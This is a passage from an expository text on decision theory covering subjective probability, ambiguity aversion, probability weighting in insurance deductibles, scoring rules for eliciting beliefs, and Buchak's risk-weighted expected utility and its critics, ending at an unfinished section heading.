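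In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) prove a general theorem that derives a unique set of probabilities from a person's choices without assuming or implying expected utility. They drop the sure-thing principle, which Allais's choices violate, and strengthen Savage's rule about bets. Under the stronger rule, a person's preference for betting on one event over another must not depend on the size of the prize, or on what the bets pay if neither event occurs. Economists call someone who satisfies the conditions probabilistically sophisticated. Such a person gives every event a probability and judges an act only by the chance it offers of each outcome. Carol qualifies, and so does anyone who maximises expected utility with a single utility function.

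The theorem keeps Savage's state-independence conditions, so it does not solve the problem of state-dependent utility. The downhearted husband would still find a bet on his wife's death as good as a one-in-three chance of the same prize, although he thinks there is a one-in-two chance that she will die.

### Unknown odds

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no probabilities, weighted or unweighted, can explain. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black from the second urn would each have a probability below 50%, which is impossible because every ball is red or black.

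State-dependent utility doesn't explain these choices. A $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black from the same urn together pay $100 whatever happens. Under expected utility, the two bets on the first urn must therefore have the same total value as the two bets on the second, so a person can't prefer the first urn for both colours. Kopylov (2003) points out in *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains* that neither Savage's derivation nor Machina and Schmeidler's applies here. He derives probabilities only for a smaller set of events that the person treats as ordinary risks, such as draws from the first urn.

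We can still describe the choices with decision weights. Suppose someone with linear utility will pay up to $40 for a $100 bet on either colour from the second urn. The colour that pays more gets a weight of 0.4 and the other gets 0.6, so red's weight is 0.4 in a bet on red and 0.6 in a bet on black.

These weights fit several different states of mind. One person may think the chance of red is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and judge each bet by the least favourable figure in that range, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. Another may think the chance is anywhere from 30% to 70% but be less pessimistic, giving the least favourable figure three times as much influence as the most favourable one, which also produces a weight of 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4. A third may think the chance is exactly 50% and give every even chance a weight of 0.4. Bets on the first urn would identify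 the third person, who would pay only $40 for those too, but would not distinguish between the first two, who differ both in what they believe and in how much they dislike unknown odds.

### Weighting or a mistaken belief?

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter states the probabilities, so researchers usually have to estimate the risks people face and guess what people think those risks are. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) faced this problem in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, which studied 4,170 households that first bought both car and home insurance from a large American insurer in the same year. Each household had chosen one deductible for collisions, one for theft or other damage to the car, and one for damage to the home. The researchers used the insurer's claims records to predict each household's chance of making a claim, which averaged about 7%, 2% and 8% for the three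 kinds of cover.

Households paid much more for low deductibles than these chances would justify. Concave utility for money could explain part of this. The researchers could separate this curvature from distorted probabilities because the menus offered more than two deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5% risk will pay $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It may have linear utility and act as if the risk were 10%, or it may use the true 5% and have sharply curved utility. In the first case it would pay another $25 to go from $500 to $250. In the second it would pay only $18.61, because curvature makes large losses matter disproportionately.

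The estimates showed a large distortion.

| Predicted chance of a claim | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated decision weight | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Weight from the 1992 formula for losses | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The estimated weights are close to the 1992 formula at 5% and 10%, but they seem to level off above zero as the risk shrinks, while the formula's weights fall to zero. For a household with a 5% risk, cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves $25 a year on average. The household would pay up to about $35 for this with the estimated curvature alone, $56 with the distortion alone, and $75 with both.

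Barseghyan and colleagues concluded that neither a form of loss aversion nor a form of disappointment aversion could explain the weights on its own, because both imply weights that rise too steeply with the risk. State-dependent utility would also be an awkward explanation. It could produce these weights by itself only if a dollar were worth more than four times as much after a claim as without one to households with a 2% risk, but only about 1.7 times as much to households with a 10% risk.

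Households' choices of deductible did not reveal whether they knew the risks and weighted them, or overestimated them. A household that thinks a 5% risk is 11% chooses the same deductible as one that knows the risk is 5% and gives it a weight of 0.11. The difference matters for advice, because information about the true risk should change the first household's mind but may leave the second household's choice unchanged.

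A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013), proposes a test for households that face two possible losses. Suppose each loss has a 9% chance, and the household ignores the possibility of suffering both. If it misjudges the risks, each loss gets a weight of about 0.15, whatever the deductibles. If it uses rank-dependent weights, the loss with the higher deductible is the worst outcome and gets 0.15, while the other loss gets the rest of the weight on the combined 18% chance, about 0.04. Extra cover for that other loss then seems hardly worth buying unless its deductible becomes the higher one, so households that use rank-dependent weights should tend to choose equal deductibles.

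In simulations with 5,000 households, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 under rank-dependent weighting and 0.05 under misperception. Even the misperception model that best fitted the first set of simulated choices produced a correlation of 0.03.

The test has not been shown to work on real households, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would. It assumes that weights depend on rank, but Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments found almost no effect of rank. If people weight each probability separately, the test would wrongly classify them as having false beliefs. It also assumes that households consider both policies together, whereas the main study assumed that they chose each deductible in isolation. A simpler test is for an adviser to tell the household that the risk is 5% and ask whether it still wants the low deductible. If the household believes the figure and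 says yes, a mistaken belief cannot explain that answer.

### Why rescaling usually fails

The rescaling argument multiplied each state's probability by some number and divided the utilities in that state by the same number. Baccelli shows that this usually stops working once decision weights vary from act to act. Take the person whose weights for the second urn are (0.4, 0.6) when red pays more and (0.6, 0.4) when black pays more. Multiply every weight on red by a and every weight on black by b. The new weights must still add up to 1 in both cases:

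0.4a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.6a + 0.4b = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = b, and then both must equal 1, so the only rescaling that works is the one that changes nothing. For someone who maximises expected utility and gives each colour a probability of 50%, the only requirement is 0.5a + 0.5b = 1. The pair a = 0.5 and b = 1.5 satisfies it, as do infinitely many others.

An example shows what the observer can learn from the changing weights. Suppose a holidaymaker gets x units of utility from $x if the weather is dry, but only x/2 if it rains. She thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%, and judges every bet by the probability in that range that gives it the lowest expected utility. She holds a bet that pays $50 if it is dry and a different amount if it rains. While the rain payout is below $100, rain is the worse state, so she gives it a weight of 0.6, and each extra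 dollar in the rain is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units of utility. Above $100, dry weather becomes the worse state, the weight on rain falls to 0.4, and an extra dollar in the rain is worth 0.2 units.

An observer who sees this drop at $100 can infer that $100 in the rain is as good to her as $50 in the dry. If money were worth the same to her in both states, the drop would come at $50. Once the observer knows how she values money, he can work out her weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If she used a single probability of 50%, an extra dollar in the rain would always be worth 0.25, so there would be no drop.

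Mononen extends this reasoning to a wide class of theories about unknown odds and allows utility to be state-dependent from the start. In the simplest case, an extremely cautious client buys insurance until she would be equally well off whether ill or healthy. If she chooses $90,000 when ill and $80,000 when healthy, those two amounts must be equally good to her. Mononen calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case".

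These results contradict two common views. Robert Nau had argued that the problem affects every theory built on payoffs, whether or not it uses expected utility. Drèze had argued that only people with some influence over an event reveal their beliefs about it, but the holidaymaker reveals beliefs about the weather without being able to influence it.

The method needs bets that change which state the person would rather be in. Such bets may be possible for rain on a holiday, but hardly for the death of Mr Smith's wife. Suppose he thinks her chance of dying is between 40% and 60%, and he is as cautious as the holidaymaker. If no prize could make her death the better outcome, he gives it a weight of 0.6 in every bet. His choices then look exactly like those of someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability, so the rescaling argument applies in full.

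### When the weights are still ambiguous

Even people whose weights change may not fully reveal their beliefs. Tsakas notes that the problem persists in some theories outside expected utility, citing a 2020 paper by Karni. A numerical example in Baccelli's paper shows one way this can happen. Suppose a traveller applies one of three sets of weights to three kinds of weather, depending on the bet.

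| | Rain | Dry | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second form | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Third form | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

The weight on dry weather varies, but snow always gets three times as much weight as rain. We can therefore double every weight on rain and reduce every weight on snow by a third without changing any row's total of 1. Rain and snow now look equally likely, and we can explain the same choices by saying that money is worth three times as much to the traveller in snow as in rain. Baccelli proves that no such alternative exists if there are as many linearly independent rows as states, meaning that none of these rows is a weighted combination of the others. That condition fails here because the second row is the average of the first and third. Mononen's condition serves the same purpose by requiring uncertainty about the relative likelihood of every pair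 of states.

The argument also assumes that the value of an outcome may depend on the state but not on which act brought it about. Otherwise we could rescale probabilities and utilities separately for each act. The person who bets on the second urn might give each colour a probability of 50%, but feel wins only 80% as strongly as usual and losses 120% as strongly. They would then make the same choices as someone who felt both at the usual strength but gave winning a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and losing a weight of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

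Baccelli thinks that such utilities have no clear interpretation. But regret seems to provide one, since on Raiffa's account of Allais's gambles, the value of $0 depends on what the person turned down. The assumption is weaker than Savage's because it allows money to be worth less in the rain, but choices cannot confirm it either.

A more basic objection is that a unique set of weights need not be a set of beliefs. The bettor who thinks the chance of red is between 40% and 60% has the same weights as the less pessimistic one who thinks it is between 30% and 70%, and this is not a result of rescaling. Baccelli accepts this objection, and also regards it as a failure of the whole approach that the answer depends on what sort of beliefs a person has. An observer can identify the weights of some people who violate expected utility, but those weights mix belief with caution. The weights of people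 who satisfy expected utility would be pure beliefs, but the observer cannot identify them.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Most researchers who need someone's probability ask for it and pay for accuracy. The commonest payment is the quadratic scoring rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. The person reports a probability r for an event and receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it happens and 1 − r² if it does not, in units of, say, $100. Someone who believes p and wants the highest average payment maximises

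p · [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) · (1 − r²).

The slope of this expression with respect to r is 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r, which is zero only at r = p, so a person does best by reporting their true probability.

*Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) analyses reports from people who use rank-dependent weights instead. If the report is above 50%, the payment is higher when the event happens, so the event gets a weight of w(p). For someone with linear utility, the best report is then w(p). With the 1992 formula for gains, a person who thinks the event is 90% likely should report about 71%. If the report is below 50%, the payment is higher when the event does not happen, so the weighting applies to the probability that it does not happen.

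| Belief | 1% | 10% | 20% | 35% to 65% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 9% | 29% | 39% | 50% | 61% | 71% | 91% |

Anyone whose belief is between about 35% and 65% should report exactly 50%. That report pays $75 whatever happens, and these people give neither side of the bet enough weight to justify giving up that certainty. Kothiyal and colleagues note that experiments often produce too many reports of exactly 50% for all of them to be true beliefs.

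*A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) builds on a method from *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) to correct reported probabilities for curved utility and probability weighting together, without measuring either. The researcher first asks for reports about events with known chances, such as draws from an urn, under the same payments as the later reports. If a person reports 71% for a known chance of 90%, the researcher reads a later report of 71% about tomorrow's weather as a belief of 90%.

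The correction can't recover a belief from a report of 50%, because many known chances lead to that report. Kothiyal and colleagues solve this by paying a fixed bonus if the event happens. With a bonus of $100, the person is always better off when the event happens, so the event gets the weight w(p) at every report. Beliefs of 40%, 50% and 60% then produce different reports, so the researcher can recover the belief from the report.

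Neither method corrects for a dislike of unknown odds. The corrected figure is the known chance that the person treats as equivalent to the event, so someone who dislikes the second urn may have corrected figures for red and black that add up to less than 100%. Kothiyal and colleagues treat this as useful information about attitudes to ambiguity, but it remains a source of error for a researcher who wants only the belief.

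### Payment in lottery tickets

Another approach, the binarized scoring rule, rewards a more accurate report with a higher chance of a fixed prize instead of more money. According to *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, Smith introduced the idea in 1961, and Hossain and Okui popularised it in 2013. The only possible outcomes are winning the prize and not winning it, so the curvature of utility for money makes no difference. Sandroni and Shmaya state the general principle that an expert who receives the larger of two rewards with odds proportional to a suitable score should report honestly, even if nobody knows the expert's attitude to risk.

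Someone who believes the event is 90% likely and reports 90% has an overall chance of winning of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 91%. If they report 71% instead, the chance is about 87.4%. Even Carol should report honestly, since she prefers a larger chance of a prize to a smaller one, however she weights them. But this assumes that she works out the overall chance. If she weights the uncertainty about the event and the uncertainty in the lottery separately, her report may again be distorted. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) found evidence that people paid in this way behave as if their utility were linear, and showed that the method also works for some preferences outside expected utility.

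However, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's 2022 experiment used this scoring rule, and showing people the details of the payments made their reports less accurate. If the incentives were what made people report honestly, explaining them should not have made the reports worse.

One possible reason is that the incentives are weak. The chance of winning falls by the square of the error, so reporting 71% instead of 90% lowers it by 3.6 percentage points, an expected loss of 36 cents on a $10 prize. Someone who finds a cautious report more comfortable, or who misunderstands the formula, therefore loses very little.

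### Stakes in the event

All these methods assume that the person has no other stake in the event. In 1988 the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed that outside stakes can distort the probabilities people report under scoring rules and other common methods. The property expert has such a stake because her houses make her richer when prices rise. She thinks a rise and a fall equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to her if prices rise as if they fall. If a quadratic scoring rule pays her small sums, her best report, r, satisfies r/(1 − r) = 1/4, so she reports a 20% chance of a rise.

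Paying her in lottery tickets doesn't help, because a small prize is also worth a quarter as much to her if prices rise. Offerman and colleagues' correction doesn't help either, because it calibrates her reports using draws from an urn, in which she has no stake. Both methods deal with how she treats chances and sums of money in general, but not with how much money is worth to her in one particular state.

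Paying people to report their beliefs can also give them a new stake in the outcome. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* describes a student who answers a multiple-choice question and then reports how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a right answer pays $10, and a quadratic rule pays up to $20 for the report. If the student's best guess has a 40% chance of being right, choosing it and reporting 40% earns $19.20 on average. But if the student knows that one of the options is wrong, choosing it and reporting 0% earns a certain $20. The paper shows that researchers can often avoid this problem by asking a different question, such as what payoff the student expects.

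Tsakas's proxy method was designed for people with outside stakes, but it relies on accurate answers about the proxy. In the drug trial, the paralysed man's wife thought that if he recovered, there was a 60% chance he had received the drug, and if he did not, a 20% chance. Since the true chance of receiving the drug was 50%, these beliefs implied a 75% chance of recovery. If she weights probabilities by the 1992 formula and treats each question as a separate bet under a quadratic rule, she would instead report 50% and 39%. The economist would then solve 0.50r + 0.39(1 − r) = 0.50, where r is her probability of recovery, and get r = 1, concluding that she is certain her husband will recover.

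With Kothiyal and colleagues' bonus, she would report about 47% and 26%. If the economist had already tested her on known chances and found that she gives these reports for chances of 60% and 20%, the equation would again give 75%. This assumes that she treats the unknown odds in her husband's case as she treats the known odds in the test.

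## Can it be rational to give bad outcomes extra weight?

Kate books the mediocre restaurant even though she and Nate agree about the odds and about how good each dinner would be. According to expected utility theory, she is making a mistake. Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* argues that her choice can be rational.

### Buchak's argument

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) gives the example of someone choosing between a risky start-up and a dull but stable job. The job has a utility of 4, and the start-up has four possible outcomes.

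| | Fails | Does moderately well | Does very well | Does amazingly well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Utility | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, just above the job's. We can get the same total by adding up improvements. The person is certain of at least 1, and has an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1:

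1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Written this way, the formula assumes that a possible benefit should count in exact proportion to its probability. Buchak argues that a person's beliefs and utilities do not settle whether it should. The person believes there is an 80% chance of avoiding failure, and values avoiding it at 3 or more. Reasonable people may still disagree about how far that chance makes up for the 20% chance of failing. With the risk function r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 3.10 and the person should take the job. With r(p) = √p, which favours good outcomes, the start-up is worth 4.88.

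With the function r(p) = p², a gamble is worth the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result, because the chance that both plays reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does.

Buchak presents this as a theory of how to choose means to one's ends. Someone who maximises expected utility also takes a view about how much a chance of a benefit should count, namely that the risk function is r(p) = p. Buchak proves that if a person's preferences satisfy axioms weaker than those for expected utility, exactly one probability function and one risk function fit them, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

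Expected utility theorists usually explain caution by saying that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. This explanation has implausible implications when people refuse small bets. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) cites a calculation by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 at any wealth below $300,000. If they maximise expected utility, then with $290,000 they must also refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. Someone with linear utility and r(p) = p² would refuse the first bet and accept the second.

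Stefánsson (2018) considers a person who refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, which seems reasonable. He concludes that the best argument against such moderate caution relies on an assumption which anyone should doubt if they think risk aversion can be rational.

### The sure-thing principle

In each of Allais's pairs, tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever gamble the person chooses. The choice therefore makes no difference if one of those tickets comes up, and if another ticket comes up, the person doesn't receive what tickets 1–89 would have paid. It is hard to see why those payments should affect the choice. This is the intuitive case for treating the sure-thing principle as a rule of rationality.

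Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that the value of one part of a gamble can depend on the rest. In gamble A, only ticket 100 pays nothing, while in gamble C it is one of 90 tickets that pay nothing. A person who cares about the worst that could happen cares about a feature of the whole gamble. Insisting that each part must have a fixed value assumes the principle in dispute. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the principle is false, so critics have looked for practical harm in violating it.

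Giving bad outcomes extra weight makes decisions harder to simplify. The philosopher Rachael Briggs imagines someone buying a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. An expected utility maximiser can work out an average value for "cursed" and another for "not cursed", then combine them. Briggs objects that people with Buchak's preferences cannot do this, though Buchak shows that they sometimes can. In the example, every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so they can calculate the contribution of the cursed cases separately as long as the overall chance of a curse stays fixed. But they can't divide the cases into "topping" and "no topping" in the same way, because neither group is uniformly worse than the other.

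### Refusing free information

Briggs (2020) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that violating the principle can also lead people to adopt a plan when another available plan would be better in every state. Briggs's example is Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p².

Rhoda's utilities are the same as before, 1 for $1 million and 1.4 for $5 million. She values gamble B, the certain million, at 1 and gamble A at 0.984, so she prefers B. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is between 1 and 89 or between 90 and 100, and to pay her a small sum, worth 0.01 in utility, for listening.

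If the ticket is in 1–89, both gambles pay $1 million. If it is in 90–100, gamble A gives Rhoda a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which is then worth (10/11)² × 1.4 = 1.16 to her, so she will switch to A. She can foresee that accepting the offer would leave her with gamble A plus the payment, worth 0.994 to her now, while refusing it would leave her with the certain million, worth 1. She therefore turns down free information and the payment that comes with it. If she had listened, taken the payment and still chosen B, she would have been better off than by refusing, whichever ticket came up.

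Decision theorists call Rhoda's choice here sophisticated because she predicts what she will want later and plans around it. A resolute chooser would decide on a plan at the start, accept the payment and stick with B. A naive chooser would make the same plan and then abandon it. Buchak agrees that naive choice can be irrational, and Briggs does not dispute that resolute choice avoids the problem, so they disagree only about sophisticated choice.

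Briggs argues that the better plan is available to Rhoda because she can take each step in it. Buchak answers that sophisticated choice makes sense only if we treat a person's later self like another person, whose decisions she can predict but not make. On that view, Rhoda now and Rhoda later are like two players in a game who each do their best and still reach a result that is worse for both. If we instead think of Rhoda as a single agent over time, she should be resolute. Buchak admits that her theory cannot be combined with both sophisticated choice and the view that rationality applies to a person's life as a whole.

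The resolute reply seems better, but real people would find it hard to follow. A cautious client who doubts her own resolve may have a reason not to hear an adviser's forecast, even though it is free.

### Averages and the long run

Another argument for expected utility, which Clatterbuck and colleagues list as one of its two standard defences, is that it does better over many choices. With linear utility, Rhoda values an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299 at −100 + 0.25 × 399 = −$0.25, so she refuses the bet. Yet 100 such bets would bring in $9,950 on average, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of an overall loss.

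Rhoda can reply that she would gladly accept all 100 bets together. The package is worth about $8,800 to her, the average of the worse of two such series. The objection has more force if she learns the result of each bet before deciding on the next. If she has no other risks and is a sophisticated chooser, she will refuse the last bet, since by then it stands alone. Knowing this, she will refuse the one before it, and so on back to the first. To get the package, she again has to be resolute. The argument also has little bearing on a choice a person makes once, such as whether to join a start-up.

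Richard Pettigrew gives a different reason to favour averages, based on accuracy. Suppose one bet pays 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays 100 if it lands tails. An expected utility maximiser values each at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet will be worth 100 and the other 0, so the maximiser's squared errors add up to 5,000 and Rhoda's to 6,250. Buchak replies that Rhoda isn't estimating what a bet will pay when she values it. Rhoda can agree that the average is 50 and still think it doesn't make up for the risk of getting nothing. The accuracy argument works only if valuing a bet is a kind of forecasting, which a defender of Buchak's theory has no reason to accept.

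### Counting life's other risks

Unlike expected utility theory, Buchak's theory doesn't let us replace a group of outcomes with their average. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) gives the example of a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. If r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 5/9. But if we first combine the two lower outcomes into one, worth 1/4, the gamble is worth only 4/9. Buchak therefore requires people to include everything they care about when they describe outcomes.

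But $1 million is not a final outcome in this sense. A person who wins it may still fall ill, lose the money or have an unusually good life. Thoma and Weisberg represent this by replacing each sum of money with a bell curve of possible utilities. They use Buchak's own example, in which $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and give each curve a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Value with r(p) = p² | A | B (the certain million) | C | D |
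|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money as the final outcome | 0.990 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| With life's other risks | 0.900 | 0.887 | −0.073 | −0.079 |

With the other risks included, gamble A beats the certain million and the Allais pattern disappears. The certain million had appealed to Rhoda because it was safe, and it no longer is.

The effect is even stronger for small stakes. Suppose Rhoda's utility is linear in money and her finances for the coming year follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000. The bet to lose $100 or win $299, which she would refuse in isolation, adds about $98 to the value of her prospects, close to its average payoff of $99.50.

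Thoma and Weisberg looked for other risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ that would restore Allais's choices. With a standard deviation of 0.2 they found none, and with 0.19 they found only exponents between 2.5 and 2.6, which describe a very cautious person. An exponent of about 2.6 gives the worse half of outcomes five times as much weight as the better half, and according to Mogensen, Buchak thinks this is close to the limit of what is reasonable. A standard deviation of 0.1 allows a wider range of exponents, from 2.05 to almost 2.9, but it also implies that a person who wins $1 million is virtually certain to have a better life than they would have expected without it.

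The first of two answers in Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) is that the curves should be lopsided, because money mainly protects people from the worst outcomes. If the curves are lopsided and $5 million is worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, r(p) = p² again produces Allais's choices, with what Buchak calls a spread of 0.17. But 0.17 is the scale parameter of a skewed curve whose standard deviation is only about 0.11. Under her curves, a winner still has only about 3 chances in 10 million of ending up no better off than they would have expected to be without the money.

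The second answer is more convincing. Allais's choices are a thought experiment, and people who consider them treat $1 million as valuable for its own sake. Similar choices about health show the same pattern, and health is more plausibly valuable in that way. If people reason well about the simplified choice, expected utility theory is incomplete, even if the same reasoning would be a mistake in real life. Buchak's claim about rationality still stands, but it is less useful to an adviser because real clients always face other risks. Her theory would differ most from expected utility theory when the stakes are large compared with the rest of a client's uncertainty, as they may be for the start-up.

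### Putting risk into the outcomes

We can also keep the expected utility formula and include the caution in the utilities. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that this can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. His method treats "$1 million from gamble A" and "$1 million from gamble D" as different outcomes. To find the new utility of an outcome, we multiply its old utility by its decision weight and divide by its probability. For Rhoda, with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.4, this gives:

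| | New utility of $0 | New utility of $1 million | New utility of $5 million | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.984 |
| B | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| C | 0 | – | 0.14 | 0.0140 |
| D | 0 | 0.11 | – | 0.0121 |

Rhoda now maximises expected utility when she chooses B over A and C over D. But the new utilities are strange, because $5 million in gamble A appears to be worth much less than $1 million. Buchak also points out that the order of the new utilities can depend on where we put the zero point, which is supposed to be arbitrary. If we subtract 1.4 from each of Rhoda's original utilities and repeat the calculation, the outcomes of gamble A get new utilities of −2.79, −0.44 and 0, and $5 million becomes the best outcome, even though her preferences among the gambles haven't changed. Buchak concludes that the new utility is a "muddle" of two separate attitudes.

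For an adviser, the main problem is that the new utilities depend on the probabilities, even though the formula still has a separate term for each. If the chance of winning $5 million in gamble C rose from 10% to 20%, the new utility of winning it would double, from 0.14 to 0.28. A client therefore could not state these utilities first and leave the probabilities to a forecaster.

We also can't let clients assign any utility they like to each outcome of each gamble because, as Buchak notes, any probabilities would then fit their choices. This is a more severe form of the rescaling problem. Pettigrew avoids it by calculating the new utilities from a fixed rule, but the rule requires Rhoda's risk function as an input.

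Stefánsson and Bradley propose a more natural version, in which people can value chances themselves. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Bengt Hansson, a gambler owns one copy of a favourite book and refuses to trade it for an even chance of three copies or none. He doesn't mind risk but has little use for a second or third copy. Someone else might refuse the same trade because they dislike gambling. Standard expected utility theory represents both people with the same utility curve for books. Stefánsson and Bradley distinguish them by giving each person one curve for quantities of a good and another for chances of getting it.

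On this view, Rhoda gets a chance for certain whichever option she chooses: a 10% chance of $5 million from C, or an 11% chance of $1 million from D. If she values the first chance at 0.0140 and the second at 0.0121, she maximises expected utility by choosing C. The standard theory would also require a 10% chance of a prize to be worth exactly a tenth of the prize. Stefánsson and Bradley show that this amounts to saying nobody should care what the chance of an outcome was once they know whether it happened. They regard that as a claim about what is worth valuing, which goes beyond consistency. In an earlier paper, they ask whether someone who has just won a lottery should care that the chance of winning was only one in ten billion. Fairness is another case, since people often think it matters to give everyone a chance at something only one of them can have.

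We can test the proposal with two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. If Rhoda's utility is linear in money, she values an even chance of $10 at a quarter of the value of $10. A bet on the second coin gives her either a certain $10 or no chance of it, which averages out at half the value of $10. She should therefore prefer the coin with unknown odds, while most people prefer the fair one. Stefánsson and Bradley can explain the usual preference by supposing that both money and chances have diminishing value, but Rhoda is cautious in a different way.

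Buchak holds that an attitude to risk is a way of arranging the pursuit of one's aims, distinct from both beliefs and desires. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that it works like a desire, because cautious people try to make the world fit their caution by hedging and refusing bets. If they are right, an adviser who asks only how much each outcome is worth to a client leaves out some of the client's values.

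Including chances among those values makes the adviser's task harder. When a forecast changes from 10% to 15%, the client faces a different outcome, and the adviser has to know what the new chance is worth to the client. That may also depend on the kind of good at stake. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine a professional gambler who cares only about average winnings in the casino but is extremely cautious about his health.

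### Caution and prospect theory

Buchak's argument best supports consistently giving extra weight to bad outcomes. The usual weights in prospect theory, called inverse-S weights after the shape of their curve, also give extra weight to unlikely good outcomes. If a gamble has a 10% chance of its worst prize, an 80% chance of a middling one and a 10% chance of its best, these weights typically give both the worst and the best prize a weight of more than 10%.

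| Decision weight | Worst prize | Middling prize | Best prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| r(p) = p² | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 1992 formula for gains | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Rhoda can explain her weights by saying that she wants security. Someone with the 1992 weights cannot, because those weights also give the best prize almost twice its proper weight. Buchak's formula allows such a risk function, so the function is not incoherent by her standards, but few philosophers defend it as reasonable. It is easier to explain as difficulty judging small chances, or as excitement about winning.

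The philosopher James Joyce argues that loss aversion, combined with a reference point that depends on how a choice is described, explains Allais's choices without Buchak's theory. Buchak agrees that these tendencies are irrational and could produce the choices, but thinks that different people have different reasons. She cites a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that gave 38 people similar choices about health. Fourteen showed the Allais pattern, and seven of them explained both of their choices. Buchak thinks two gave reasons that fit her theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three gave a mixture. Seven people are too few to show which reason is more common.

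The same question arises about Carol, who insures against a 10% chance of losing $1,000 as if the chance were 20%. The loss would get a weight of 0.19 with r(p) = p² and 0.17 with the 1992 formula for losses, so her purchase fits either account fairly well. An adviser could learn more by asking what she would pay to avoid a 90% chance of the same loss. If her utility is linear and she is cautious in Rhoda's way, she should pay up to $990. If she has the 1992 weights, she would pay only about $770. That is less than the average loss of $900, so a wish for security could not explain it.

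## Do people stand by these preferences after reflection?

Buchak's arguments might justify Carol's $200 policy, but only if she pays that much because she wants the security. She may instead have misunderstood the policy or failed to take in the 10% figure. Or she may understand both but find it hard to work out what the cover is worth, and settle on a rough estimate that is too high.

We can call these explanations considered preference, misunderstanding and noisy calculation. Each could explain the same purchase, but they lead to different predictions. If Carol misunderstood the policy, a clearer explanation should correct the misunderstanding. If her calculations are noisy, she should make similar errors in problems of the same form that involve no risk. If she has a considered preference, she should keep it after hearing a clear explanation and seeing what else it commits her to.

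### Savage's change of mind

When Savage first saw Allais's gambles, he made the usual choices, preferring B to A and C to D. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he describes how he then set the gambles out by ticket number. Tickets 1–89 made no difference to either choice, so he asked himself what he would want if the winning ticket were one of the other eleven. He decided he would rather have the smaller prize for certain than a 10/11 chance of the larger one. He still preferred B to A, but he switched from C to D and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man who adds a $94 radio to the price of a new car because the difference seems trivial, then realises he would never pay $94 for a radio if he already owned the car.

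Savage saw from the table that his choices conflicted with the sure-thing principle. Someone who agrees with Buchak could look at the same table and keep both choices, because the conflict doesn't show that the principle should take priority over them.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave people versions of Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, showed them written arguments for and against their choices, and let them choose again. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022) reports that few of these participants changed their choices, and that choices violating the sure-thing principle remained the most common. Participants evidently did not switch just because an experimenter showed them an opposing argument. But we can't tell whether those who kept their choices had considered that argument and rejected it, had not understood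 it, or did not want to think about the problem again.

### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

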